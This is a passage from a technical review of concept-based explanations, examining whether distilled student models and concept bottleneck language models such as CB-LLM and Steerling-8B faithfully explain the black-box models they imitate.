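The minimum is high only when both concepts are present, and the maximum is high when either one is. The weights are positive and add up to 1, which makes each concept's importance easy to calculate. But because the weights are positive, no concept can count against a class, a limitation ConceptDistil shares.

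One loss makes the student match the teacher's outputs. Another trains a network to predict the activations in the teacher's last hidden layer from the student's combined values, and vice versa. Atienza and colleagues intend this to ensure that the student gives the same answers for the same reasons. But two sets of internal values can predict each other because both reflect the same property of the image, even if the teacher doesn't use that property to reach its answer.

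## Does a student that matches the black box also explain it?

In the invented example from the first section, the student's grades matched the teacher's on all five knee films, although the student graded by bone spurs and the teacher by a clinic's stamp. A radiologist who accepts the student's explanation relies on three claims: that the two models give the same grade, that the concept scores are right about the film, and that the teacher uses those concepts in the way the student does. Fidelity is evidence only for the first claim.

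A perfect match on every input would be much stronger evidence than a match on a test set. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* calls a student a "faithful surrogate" only if its outputs equal the teacher's throughout a chosen domain. If covering the stamp changed the teacher's grade, it would also change the grade from such a student. But the student's "bone spur" score could still be detecting the stamp, because equal outputs don't show that the concept names are right.

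### High fidelity from a constant

Suppose a teacher gives a fraud score of 0.05 to 90% of transactions and 0.95 to the other 10%. A student that always outputs 0.05 has an error of 0 on most transactions and 0.9 on the rest, so its average error is 0.09. Fidelity, measured as 1 minus the average absolute error, is therefore 91%, although this student uses no concepts and never flags a transaction.

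The problem becomes visible when fidelity is calculated separately for the two groups, giving 100% and 10%. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, describes this kind of per-class calculation for unbalanced data. The problem also shows up in $R^2$, which compares the student's squared error with that of always predicting the teacher's average score. Here $R^2$ is −0.11, so the student does slightly worse than that constant prediction.

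Bento and colleagues did not report what fidelity a constant output would have had in their test of ConceptDistil, but a figure from Moreira and colleagues allows a rough estimate. They report a fraud rate of 21.6% for what appears to be the same sample of uncertain transactions. If the teacher's average score is close to that, a student that always outputs zero has a fidelity of about 78%. ConceptDistil, with a fidelity of 91.4% for the boosted trees and 97.1% for the neural network, would then have removed about 60% and 87% of the constant's error, respectively. These are real improvements, but less impressive than the original percentages suggest.

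Agreement can also look high because the inputs fall into two obvious groups. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) compared how strongly different language models favoured "yes" over "no" on questions about a passage. For Llama 3-8B and GPT-4o, the squared correlation was 0.66 over all questions. Among questions with the same correct answer, it was 0.42 for one answer and 0.35 for the other. Much of the overall agreement came from both models separating the questions whose correct answer was "yes" from those whose correct answer was "no".

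### Weights that depend on the input

ConceptDistil's score is a weighted average of the concept probabilities. If "suspicious email" has a probability of 0.9 and "suspicious device" has a probability of 0.1, equal weights give a score of 0.5, while weights of 0.875 and 0.125 give $0.7875+0.0125=0.8$. Changing the weights can therefore raise the score without changing the concept probabilities.

The student computes its weights from the whole transaction, so the weights can carry information that the concepts leave out. Suppose the teacher raises its score because of the country of delivery, which is not on the concept list. The student can match the increase by moving weight to the email. An analyst would then see the email's contribution rise from 0.45 to 0.79, although the email had nothing to do with the increase.

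This channel stays open even if the distillation loss is blocked from changing the concept scores or the model is trained in two stages, because the weights still depend on the transaction. A direct test would give every transaction the same weights and measure how much fidelity drops. Bento and colleagues don't report such a test, so we can't tell from their results how much of the match comes from the concepts.

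The local variant of DiConStruct has a wider side channel, because its weights depend partly on the teacher's score. Take a simplified student with one concept and no bias term. To reproduce a teacher score $t$ from a concept probability $\hat c$, it needs the weight

$$w=\frac{\ell(t)}{\ell(\hat c)},$$

where $\ell$ is the logit. For a teacher score of 0.8, the weight is 0.63 if the concept probability is 0.9, and 3.4 if it is 0.6. If the probability is 0.2, a weight of −1 works. Any concept can therefore "explain" any score, unless its probability is exactly 50%.

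The local variant's high fidelity is therefore not evidence that the concepts explain the teacher. Access to the teacher's score also makes the variant's "what if" estimates less reliable. When the variant estimates what the score would have been without a suspicious device, its weights still depend on the teacher's score with the device present.

The global variant, whose weights are fixed, doesn't have this problem. Moreira and colleagues hope that analysts will discover the teacher's biases by studying such explanations, since a student copies whatever shortcuts its teacher uses. This can work if one of the concepts describes the shortcut. If none does, the student either fails to match the teacher or matches it through extra information in the soft scores, and the shortcut doesn't appear by name in either case.

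### What a close match can leave out

A student can match its teacher's predictions closely without capturing what makes the teacher accurate. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs and a linear regression to imitate the network. The student accounted for 92% of the variance in the network's predictions. On the actual costs, the network had an $R^2$ of 0.87 and the student 0.67, compared with 0.78 for a linear regression trained directly on the costs.

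The student can still be a good description of the network, because a good copy should repeat the original's mistakes. But the network's advantage over a linear model came from behaviour that the student didn't reproduce. Someone who chose the network for its extra accuracy would get an explanation that omits the source of that accuracy.

The student did 11 points worse than the ordinary regression, which suggests that it copied systematic errors from the network, though some of the difference may be chance. If the network had learned the true average cost for every kind of customer, its best linear copy would also be the best linear fit to the costs.

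Eshbaugh also tested what happens when the data shift. He trained a network on California house prices from the middle 80% of the income range. Its student's fidelity was about 0.65 for both middle and high incomes but 0.29 for the lowest tenth. An auditor who checked the explanation only on middle incomes would not have known that it failed for poorer areas.

The student predicted actual prices worse than the network at middle incomes but better at high incomes, although its fidelity was the same in both ranges. Measuring fidelity therefore did not reveal that the network itself had become less reliable at high incomes. Eshbaugh's students used the original features rather than concepts, but the results do not depend on that difference.

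### Same answers, different reasons

Researchers can find out what a model relies on by changing the input and watching the output. Chlenski and colleagues deleted each sentence of a passage in turn and recorded how the answers of 11 language models shifted. The median squared correlation between pairs of models was 0.72 for the original answers and 0.45 for the effects of deleting sentences. Even for the most similar pair, two versions of Llama with 70 billion parameters, the squared correlation fell from 0.96 to 0.83.

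Part of this gap reflects the inflated agreement on answers described above. The gap narrowed when Chlenski and colleagues compared only questions with the same correct answer, and it reversed on questions that both models answered correctly. None of the models was trained to imitate another, so the numbers may not apply to distilled students.

Similar internal values did not guarantee similar reasons either. Among the open models, attention patterns, which record how much each part of the text feeds into the processing of the others, had a median squared correlation of 0.90. Yet one model's attention predicted less than 1% of the variation in how another responded to deletions. This is a reason to be cautious about students like the one Atienza and colleagues built, which learns to align its internal values with the teacher's.

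Tredowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *AtomEx*, ran a similar test on a student trained to imitate an image classifier. The student explains the teacher's decisions about one class at a time. It uses the teacher's activations to sort small regions of the image into recurring groups, which people name afterwards. Each group that covers enough of the image adds points to a score, and the required score in their example was 5. One school bus scored 14, for groups such as window rows and yellow panels, while an ambulance scored 2, for its wheels.

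Across 20 randomly chosen classes, the scorecards matched 98.4% of the teacher's decisions, with acceptances and rejections weighted equally. But most test images were easy to reject. When the teacher rejected an image from one of the five most similar classes, the scorecards also rejected it only 62% of the time, and only 16% of the time for beagles.

Tredowicz and colleagues then replaced one group's pixels with pixels from another image and ran the result through both models. They used the flexible network rather than the scorecard they derive from it, but report that the scorecard behaves much the same.

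| Test | Beagle | School bus |
|---|---|---|
| Edits that changed the teacher's decision | 84 of 1,040 | 79 of 1,216 |
| Share of those changes that the student followed | 2% | 4% |
| Edits that moved both models' scores in the same direction | 72% | 77% |

The student's output usually moved in the right direction, but almost never far enough to change its decision. That decision depends on several groups at once, so it does not change when one is removed, while the teacher's sometimes does. Measuring overall agreement on the edited images would have hidden this difference. The teacher kept its decision in over 90% of them, so a student that never changed its decision would have scored very highly.

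The edited images are unnatural, and some of the teacher's changes may be reactions to the pasted pixels. That probably isn't the whole explanation, because the student did much better on the same test with chest X-rays, following 72% of the teacher's changes for fluid around the lungs and 59% for fluid in the lungs. Tredowicz and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the task. The X-ray teacher has one score per finding, whereas the teacher for everyday photographs doesn't predict "beagle" if any of 999 other classes scores higher, and the class that scores highest varies from image to image.

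Training the student on the teacher's confidence instead of its yes-or-no decisions raised the share of changes the student followed to only 12%. Tredowicz and colleagues therefore present the scorecards as accurate predictions of the teacher's outputs, not as verified explanations of what causes them.

### When concept scores learned elsewhere stay correct

An explanation also depends on the concept scores being right. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* analyses this for models that predict concepts from a trained network's activations. It calls a concept layer faithful if its expected error against the true concepts is as low as possible on the task's images.

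Task accuracy doesn't measure whether the student explains the black box, as the earlier tests with random concepts showed. The paper also proves that random concepts can sometimes reproduce a network's predictions exactly, even when there are fewer concepts than the network has features. If the activations vary in only $m$ independent directions and the final layer is linear, $m$ random concepts are enough. For example, a network with a linear final layer and 2,048 activations that vary in 100 independent directions would need only 100 meaningless concepts.

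Developers often train the concept layer on a separate collection of labelled images. A layer that learned "striped" from fabric may then fail on zebras. Adapting a known result about learning across datasets, the paper bounds the error on the task:

$$J_{\text{task}}\le J_{\text{aux}}+\tfrac12 d+\Omega+\lambda.$$

$J_{\text{aux}}$ is the error on the separate collection, and $\Omega$ allows for the limited number of examples. $\lambda$ is the lowest combined error that one concept layer could achieve on both sets of images. The paper treats $\lambda$ as negligible if the concept means the same thing in both sets, although a linear layer might still be unable to detect both kinds of stripes.

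The remaining term, $d$, measures how different the two sets are. To estimate it, developers train a simple classifier to tell which set an image came from. If that classifier's error rate is $\varepsilon$, then $d\approx2(1-2\varepsilon)$. At an error rate of 50%, the classifier can't tell the sets apart and $d$ is 0. At 10%, $d$ is 1.6 and adds 0.8 to the bound, which makes the bound nearly uninformative for an error that runs from 0 to 1. The term $d$ works much better as a warning sign. Its correlation with the actual errors was above 0.9 in the paper's tests, and estimating it requires no concept labels from the task.

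The alternative is to let a model such as CLIP label the task images. If $\delta(x)$ is the labelling error on image $x$ and $a(x)$ are the network's activations, a linear concept layer trained on these labels is faithful when

$$\mathbb E\big[\delta(x)\,a_j(x)\big]=0 \quad\text{for every activation } j.$$

The condition holds if the labels are correct, or if the errors are unrelated to the activations and average out. It fails if the labeller marks a boat as present whenever there is water, because the concept layer can learn that mistake from the activations that respond to water.

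The paper tested both cases on computer-generated images, each showing one coloured, textured shape. A known rule maps the true concepts to one of 36 classes. The table compares a label predictor trained on the concept scores with one that applies the known rule to them. The labellers were CLIP, Grounding DINO and DINOv3, another pretrained model.

| How the concept layer was trained | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy, trained predictor | Task accuracy, known rule |
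|---|---|---|---|
| Task images, true labels | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Very different images, true labels | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| Task images, 25% random label errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Task images, CLIP's labels | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Task images, DINOv3's labels | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Task images, Grounding DINO's labels | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The trained predictor was almost perfect in every row because it could adapt to whatever the scores contained. Applying the known rule showed which scores meant what their names suggest. The concept layer trained on very different images was 98% accurate on those images, so a developer who tested it only on them would not have noticed a problem.

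Random errors did little harm, as the theory predicts, although random flips don't strictly meet its condition, because an error can only lower a label of 1 or raise a label of 0. The flips pull the scores towards the middle but leave most of them on the correct side of the cut-off, which is enough for a yes-or-no concept.

Concept accuracy can be misleading, as Grounding DINO's row shows. It rarely detected the concepts that were present, but because most concepts are absent from any one image, it could be right 85% of the time and still be nearly useless for identifying the class. The paper also suggests ranking labellers by how strongly their errors correlate with the activations. Grounding DINO ranks best on that measure too (0.142, against 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3), so the ranking isn't reliable by itself. The test images, plain shapes on a white background, are also unlike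 the photographs these labellers trained on, and the labellers may do considerably better on real photographs.

### Reviews that differ in one concept

For text, people can change one concept and leave the rest alone. *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) started with 2,299 restaurant reviews, which online workers rewrote to change one aspect: food, service, ambiance or noise. If a review praised the lobster and the decor but complained about a rude waiter, a worker might make the waiter friendly. With the rewritten versions, the collection has 15,089 texts. Five workers checked each one, and 99% of the edits had the intended effect on the aspect.

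If $x'$ is the edited version of review $x$, and $t$ gives the teacher's probabilities for one to five stars, the effect of the change is

$$t(x')-t(x).$$

An explanation method has to predict this effect from the original review and a description of the change. Its error is the average distance between the predicted and actual effects. For scale, an effect that moves all the probability from four stars to two has a length of 1.41.

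Abraham and colleagues compared six methods with a simple baseline, which finds another review with the desired aspects and takes the difference between the teacher's outputs on the two reviews. Most of the methods could not beat it. Concept activation vectors were among these, but they were at a disadvantage because they do not receive the direction of the change.

One of the methods, S-Learner, is in effect a distilled concept bottleneck. A language model scores the four aspects, and a logistic regression learns to reproduce the teacher's ratings from those scores. To predict the effect of better service, S-Learner changes the service score and recomputes the rating. The benchmark therefore directly tests whether interventions on a student predict how its teacher would respond.

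Wu, D'Oosterlink and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*, used the edited reviews for training as well as testing. Their student $s$ learns to match the teacher on the original review and also on the edited one. For the edited review, it receives only the original text and an instruction to set concept $k$ to value $v$. Leaving out the weights on the two terms, the loss is

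$$L=\text{CE}\big(t(x),\,s(x)\big)+\text{CE}\big(t(x'),\,s(x;\,k\to v)\big),$$

where CE is the cross-entropy. In one version, the instruction is an extra token added to the text. In another, the program runs a different review with the desired service through the student, copies the activations reserved for service, and inserts them into the run on the original review. Those activations are the only source of information about the change, so the student has to store there whatever about the service affects the rating.

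The table gives the error in explaining BERT, a language model fine-tuned to rate the reviews. The proxy model is the version with the extra token. "Matched reviews" are unedited reviews that match the original in every aspect except the one to be changed.

| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| S-Learner | 0.74 |
| S-Learner with edited reviews as extra training data | 0.73 |
| Proxy model trained with matched reviews | 0.63 |
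| Proxy model trained with edited reviews | 0.45 |

Extra data barely helped S-Learner, and Wu and colleagues conclude that the proxy models improved because they trained explicitly on the teacher's response to changes. That is plausible, but the students also differ in capacity. A proxy model starts as a copy of the teacher, weights included, and can respond to any detail of the wording, while S-Learner applies a linear rule to four concept scores. The comparison therefore doesn't measure how much a true bottleneck would gain from the same training.

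The proxy models can predict how the rating would change if the service were better, but they also lose an advantage of the bottleneck, because their rating doesn't follow from a short list of scores that a user can read. An alternative is to have a language model rewrite the review and then run the teacher on the new version. When GPT-3 rewrote the reviews, this method came close to the proxy models in some settings. With GPT-2 as the teacher, its error was 0.43, compared with 0.41 for the proxy model with copied activations.

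The benchmark is limited because its reviews are short, it covers only four concepts, and a worker who rewrites what a review says about the food may also change the tone. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) therefore generates texts from a known causal model. It holds all the random choices fixed, changes one concept, lets the change affect any concepts that depend on it, and has a language model write the new text. Its datasets cover disease detection, CV screening and workplace violence.

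Toker and colleagues also measure whether an explanation ranks the effects of different changes correctly, which is a fairer test for methods whose scores have no natural scale. They found substantial room for improvement in every kind of method they tried. Demographic concepts hardly affected the outputs of some models, including GPT-4o. A faithful explanation of such a model must show almost no effect of race, even if race affects who counts as qualified in the data. The texts are synthetic, so a method that does well on them might not do as well on real CVs.

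### Uses for an approximate student

An imperfect student can still be useful to someone who can check its suggestions. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026), a language model queried 32 clinical models without access to their internals and built an approximate copy of each. The copies differed from the originals by 0.126 in log-odds on average, which is about three percentage points when the predicted risk is 50%. For neural networks, the difference was about twice as large. An auditor can use such a copy to find a suspicious pattern, then test it by changing the relevant variable in the original model's input. Mistakes in the copy waste some queries but don't end up in the conclusion, although the auditor may miss a flaw that the copy doesn't reproduce.

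A fraud analyst reviewing a transaction may not need to know what the teacher's prediction was based on. The concept "suspicious delivery address" is a useful prompt to check the address even if the address played no part in that prediction, provided the concept's score is usually right. For this purpose, the concepts should be accurate, but their fidelity to the teacher hardly matters.

High fidelity on routine cases is enough for a computer to predict the teacher's decisions on those cases, but people may find it harder. Tredowicz and colleagues gave 30 participants the scorecards and some solved examples, then asked them to predict the classifier's yes-or-no answers on 24 photographs. Participants were right 60% of the time overall, but only 30% of the time on photographs where the scorecard disagreed with the classifier, because they followed the scorecard.

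An approximate student is not good enough for telling a customer why the teacher refused a payment or what change would reverse the refusal. It also can't show that the teacher ignores a clinic's stamp if the stamp isn't on the concept list. These uses require testing the teacher itself. The risk of a misleading explanation is greater when the supplier of the classifier also chooses the explanation, because several students may match the teacher equally well and only some may reveal an embarrassing feature. *How do I fool you?* (2019) studied deliberate deception of this kind through a user study, which measured whether misleading explanations led people to trust a black box designed to use features that should make them distrust it.

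Developers can also avoid the mismatch by letting the student make the decisions. Wu and colleagues found that their proxy models rated reviews about as accurately as the original models, and that they predicted their own responses to edits better than they predicted the originals' responses. An organisation that switches to the student has to validate a new model, but the explanation is at least about the model it uses.

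## Do concept bottlenecks work in language models?

To replace an ordinary language model with an interpretable one, developers need a concept bottleneck model that can generate text. Such a model has to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) from a vocabulary that can exceed 100,000 tokens, whereas a bird classifier makes a single prediction from 200 species.

No list of concepts captures everything needed to predict the next token. If a model's only concepts are four sections of a newspaper, knowing which one applies provides at most two bits of information about an entire article, while picking one of 100,000 equally likely tokens takes almost 17. Context makes most tokens far easier to predict, but no list of topics can determine whether the next word is "the" or "not". A concept bottleneck model that generates text therefore needs very many concepts, a path that bypasses them,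 or both.

### Classifying text

Classification is easier than text generation because the answer is a single label. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2025) built CB-LLMs for both tasks. Their classifier resembles the label-free bottleneck for images. *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as using ChatGPT to propose the concepts and a text embedding model to encode both the concepts and the input.

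Sun, Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Crafting Large Language Models for Enhanced Interpretability*, credit a step called Automatic Concept Correction with narrowing the accuracy gap between concept bottleneck models and ordinary language models. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* reports a remaining gap of under 1%. As with image models, matching an ordinary model's accuracy this closely doesn't show that the concepts mean what their names suggest.

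Concepts for text are also hard to check when they have no common form. *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models* points out that some machine-written concepts are topics, such as "personal threats", while others describe style, such as "irony or sarcasm". Its bottleneck, which recognises both hate speech and replies that counter it, uses simple adjectives as concepts because language models judge them well and people can easily verify them.

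### Writing text with an unnamed channel

Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey, *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, that the version of CB-LLM that generates text has an unnamed side channel alongside its concepts, and that adversarial training removes information about the concepts from this channel. One network is trained to detect the concepts in the channel, while the channel is trained to make that detection fail. Without this training, the channel might also record that a review is positive, and the model could keep writing praise after a user had switched the concept to "negative".

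The model's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, reports steerability and perplexity for four text collections. Steerability measures how well changing a concept changes the text as intended. Perplexity measures how unpredictable the text is, and lower is better.

| Model | Accuracy | Steerability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CB-LLM | 94–99% | 0.76–0.95 | 13–116 |
| CB-LLM without adversarial training | 94–99% | 0.21–0.69 | 12–59 |
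| Ordinary Llama 3, fine-tuned | 95–99% | – | 7–85 |

Adversarial training hardly affected accuracy but raised average steerability from 0.50 to 0.85. Without it, the model could recognise a concept accurately even when that concept barely controlled the text it wrote. The full model's accuracy was within 0.6 percentage points of Llama 3's on every dataset, but its perplexity was higher on three of the four, including one where it was about twice as high.

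Steering partly tests whether the concept names are accurate. If a user turns up "sport" and the model writes about sport, the name fits. But the news version has only four concepts (world, sport, business and technology), so nearly everything else in an article, including its grammar and facts, has to come through the unnamed channel. Adversarial training removes only information about the listed concepts from that channel. The design therefore suits uses such as reducing toxicity, where one broad property matters, but it can't explain why the model mentioned a particular company.

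### Labelling a trillion tokens

The company Guide Labs used a far longer list of concepts for Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model described in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. The model has 33,732 named concepts and another 101,196 unnamed ones that emerge during training.

To build the list, Guide Labs split 6.6 million documents into 44 million short chunks and had a language model tag each one, which produced 14 million different tags. A program sorted the tags into 80,000 groups, putting "missing pet" with "missing dog", and a language model named the groups that were coherent enough. Merging near-duplicates left about 33,600 concepts. Guide Labs added about 130 labels for tone, references to demographic groups, and topics relevant to AI alignment. A smaller model then learned to assign all these labels and applied them to about 11 billion chunks.

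A label means that a concept occurs somewhere in a chunk, but not where. Steerling gives concept $c$ a probability $k_{c,t}$ at each token $t$ and combines these into the probability that it occurs at least once:

$$k_c^{\text{chunk}}=1-\prod_t\,(1-k_{c,t}).$$

For three tokens with probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, this gives $1-0.9\times0.8\times0.5=0.64$. The loss compares this result with the chunk's label. It treats a missing label as "absent", although Guide Labs had trained the labelling model to treat missing labels as unknown. So if the labelling model overlooks a concept, the loss trains Steerling to predict that the concept is absent.

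### How a token's score divides

Steerling writes in blocks of 64 tokens. Each block starts out blank, and the model fills in the position it is most confident about, then the next, until the block is complete. As in other language models, a transformer network computes a hidden state $h$ for each position, and the score of token $y$ is the dot product $h\cdot W_y$, where $W_y$ is that token's vector in the output layer. Steerling first divides $h$ into three parts:

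$$h=\underbrace{\sum_i k_iK_i}_{\text{named}}+\underbrace{\sum_j u_jU_j}_{\text{discovered}}+\underbrace{\varepsilon}_{\text{remainder}}.$$

Here $k_i$ is the score of named concept $i$ and $K_i$ is its learned vector, while $u_j$ and $U_j$ are the score and vector of discovered concept $j$. Because the output layer is linear, every token's score is likewise a sum of contributions from named concepts, discovered concepts and the remainder. Suppose "goal" has a score of 6, with 2.5 from named concepts, 3 from discovered ones and 0.5 from the remainder. A user can split the 2.5 by concept and might find that 2 came from "football". In the finished model, at most 32 named and 128 discovered concepts contribute to a token.

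The three parts add up exactly to $h$ even if the concept scores are wrong, because the remainder is defined as $h$ minus the other two parts. The formula also doesn't limit what reaches the output, so Guide Labs relies on training to do this. During training, it randomly drops the remainder and teaches the discovered concepts to reproduce what the named ones leave out.

Guide Labs adds up the absolute sizes of the parts' contributions and calculates the share that comes from concepts. This share was 88% after the second stage of training and 89% after instruction tuning, which teaches the model to answer requests. But the measure combines named and discovered concepts. In the "goal" example it would be 92%, although named concepts supply only 42% of the score. The measure also ignores signs. If the two kinds of concept contributed 5 and −4 and the remainder contributed 1, it would be 90%,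 although the remainder would supply half of the final score of 2.

Named and discovered concepts also overlap. If a discovered concept tracks football as well, part of football's influence is attributed to a concept with no name. Guide Labs penalises statistical dependence between the two groups, and its measure of that dependence fell from 1.9 to 1.5 in the second stage but was 2.9 after instruction tuning.

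Even a small remainder can matter a lot. The small test model drew about 80% of its total from concepts by the same measure, yet it did much worse on HellaSwag without its remainder.

### Do Steerling's names hold?

Guide Labs first checked the training labels by having a language model rate 4.9 million of them from 1 to 5 for how well they fitted their chunks. A 2 means the concept is only weakly present, and a 3 means it is moderately present. The average was 2.94, so many of the labels fit only loosely.

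Nine annotators then looked at the words most typical of texts with a given label, without seeing the concept's name. They found a recognisable concept in 55% of cases and judged 17% incoherent. In a blind comparison covering 34 concepts, machine-written names fitted the words better than human-written names (3.98 against 3.50 out of 5), and both scored higher than decoys. This is good evidence that the names suit the labelled texts, but the study used only the labels, so it isn't evidence about Steerling's own scores.

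Guide Labs listed the tokens that each concept's vector promotes most in the trained model and had a language model rate how well they matched the concept's name. The average rating was 3.73 out of 5 after the first stage of training and 3.81 in the final version. The first-stage result is encouraging because Guide Labs hadn't directly trained for this match in that stage. However, the ratings only show that a concept promotes the right words. They don't measure whether its score is high on the right texts.

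The concept loss should measure how well the model detects concepts, but the reported value of 0.002 is little evidence either way. The labelling model assigned about eight concepts per chunk in its own test. If eight of the 33,732 concepts are present, a model that gives every concept the same tiny probability on every chunk would also have a loss of about 0.002. The loss fell as Guide Labs trained larger models, so the models were presumably learning to detect concepts, but precision and recall would measure how well.

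A concept's vector can also match its name poorly without affecting the model's performance. Early in training, the output layer receives the true labels instead of the model's own concept scores, and Guide Labs gradually reduces how often this happens. It reduced the frequency to zero in one small test model and stopped at half in another. The two models did equally well on language benchmarks, but the match between vectors and names stalled at about 2.6 in the first and reached about 3.7 in the second.

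### Steering Steerling

A user steers the model towards a concept by adding the concept's vector to the hidden states in the later layers. Guide Labs tested this on 72 random concepts. A language model rated each text from 0 to 2 for how strongly it expressed the concept and from 0 to 2 for its quality.

| Method | Concept | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention, after first stage | 0.03 | 1.11 |
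| Prompt describing the concept, after first stage | 0.91 | 1.59 |
| Steering, after first stage | 1.07 | 0.97 |
| Steering, after second stage | 1.25 | 1.06 |

Steering put more of the concept into the text than prompting did, but the text was much worse. After the first stage of training, about a third of the concepts did not respond to steering at any strength. Guide Labs therefore used the second stage to train the model to activate a concept when given its vector, and to produce words typical of that concept.

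Steering practice makes the final result weaker evidence about what the vectors mean, because a model that has learned to write about football whenever it receives the football vector may not use that vector the same way in ordinary writing. A shorter comparison is more informative, with second-stage training reaching a concept score of 1.21 without steering practice and 1.24 with it. The practice mainly improved quality, from 0.99 to 1.14.

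Subtracting a concept's vector to suppress the concept can also affect unrelated words, even when the words the vector promotes most match the concept's name. For "academic and commercial publishing", subtraction lowered the scores of publishing words but raised those of unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints". Guide Labs now lowers only the scores of tokens that the concept promotes.

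### What the concepts cost

Before instruction tuning, Steerling averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, ahead of Llama 2 7B (48.2%) and DeepSeek 7B (49.3%) but behind four other open models of similar size, which scored between 60% and 67%. All six used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training. After instruction tuning, Steerling averaged 33.6% on a different set of six benchmarks, while Llama 3 8B, LLaDA 8B and OLMo 2 7B scored between 52% and 55%. Guide Labs calls the model competitive, which is reasonable given how little computing power it was trained with, but not in comparison with the best models of its size.

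These comparisons can't isolate the concepts' effect on performance, because the models also differ in their data and training methods. For a more controlled test, Guide Labs trained small models with and without the concept module. It concluded that the module causes a small, fixed change in how performance grows with computing power, and that all four of its interpretability measures improve with scale.

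That is promising, but the small models with concepts covered only a thirtyfold range of computing power, and Steerling used about 250 times as much as the largest of them. Guide Labs predicted Steerling's loss fairly well from these models (2.61, against an actual 2.72). The score for the match between vectors and names was 3.77, slightly below the two predicted values of 3.87 and 3.97. There was no 8-billion-parameter model without concepts to compare directly with Steerling.

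### Designed or discovered concepts

The case for building concepts into a language model starts with the fact that they are hard to find after training. Shani (2026), in *From Found to Designed*, points out that when researchers retrain sparse autoencoders from different random starting points, only a fraction of the features recur, so what an auditor finds may depend on the training run. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* argues that a fixed list of concepts solves this, because every model trained on it divides its outputs among the same named concepts.

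A fixed list of concepts keeps the names the same across training runs, but the vectors behind them could still represent different things in each run. Shani suggests checking whether concepts stay the same when training begins from a different random starting point, and notes that researchers have mostly run such checks on features found after training, not on bottlenecks.

Designed concepts have a clear advantage over probes, which can detect information that a model never uses. Gao and colleagues count a model as intrinsically interpretable if its readable parts lie on the path to the output, so that changing them changes the answer. CB-LLM and Steerling both qualify. But a model whose named concepts only slightly influenced its output would also qualify, so the criterion doesn't measure how much the concepts explain. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that designs with side channels give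 up some of the correspondence between explanation and computation to gain capability. They also point out that the field has no accepted measure of how good or complete such explanations are.

The opposing argument is that the unnamed part may hold the most important information. Guide Labs says its concepts mostly describe what a text is about. A concept such as "drug safety" could raise the scores of both "safe" and "unsafe" without explaining why the model chose one over the other, which is what a patient would need to know. Shani warns that fixing the concepts too early may erase distinctions that a model would otherwise learn. An unnamed channel lets the model keep those distinctions, but users can't read them.

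Listing concepts also doesn't explain how they combine. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" involve the same concepts. Shani notes that making concepts explicit doesn't ensure that they combine by reusable rules. Steerling adds the concepts' contributions together, so the transformer has to encode who bit whom before the concept module.

The concept module contains about 4% of Steerling's parameters, and nearly all the computation that produces the concept scores happens before it. Guide Labs doesn't claim to explain that earlier computation, so a user can learn that the concept "tax fraud" raised the score of a word, but not why that concept scored as it did. The explanations would have this limit even if the remainder were zero.

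These gaps may not matter much for controlling the topic or tone of a text, because the user can check the result by reading it. They matter far more to an auditor looking for an influence that nobody anticipated, because the list of concepts is unlikely to include it. The discovered concepts, which make up three-quarters of Steerling's total, might capture that influence. But someone would have to work out what they mean after training, with the same uncertainty as in interpreting the features of a sparse autoencoder.
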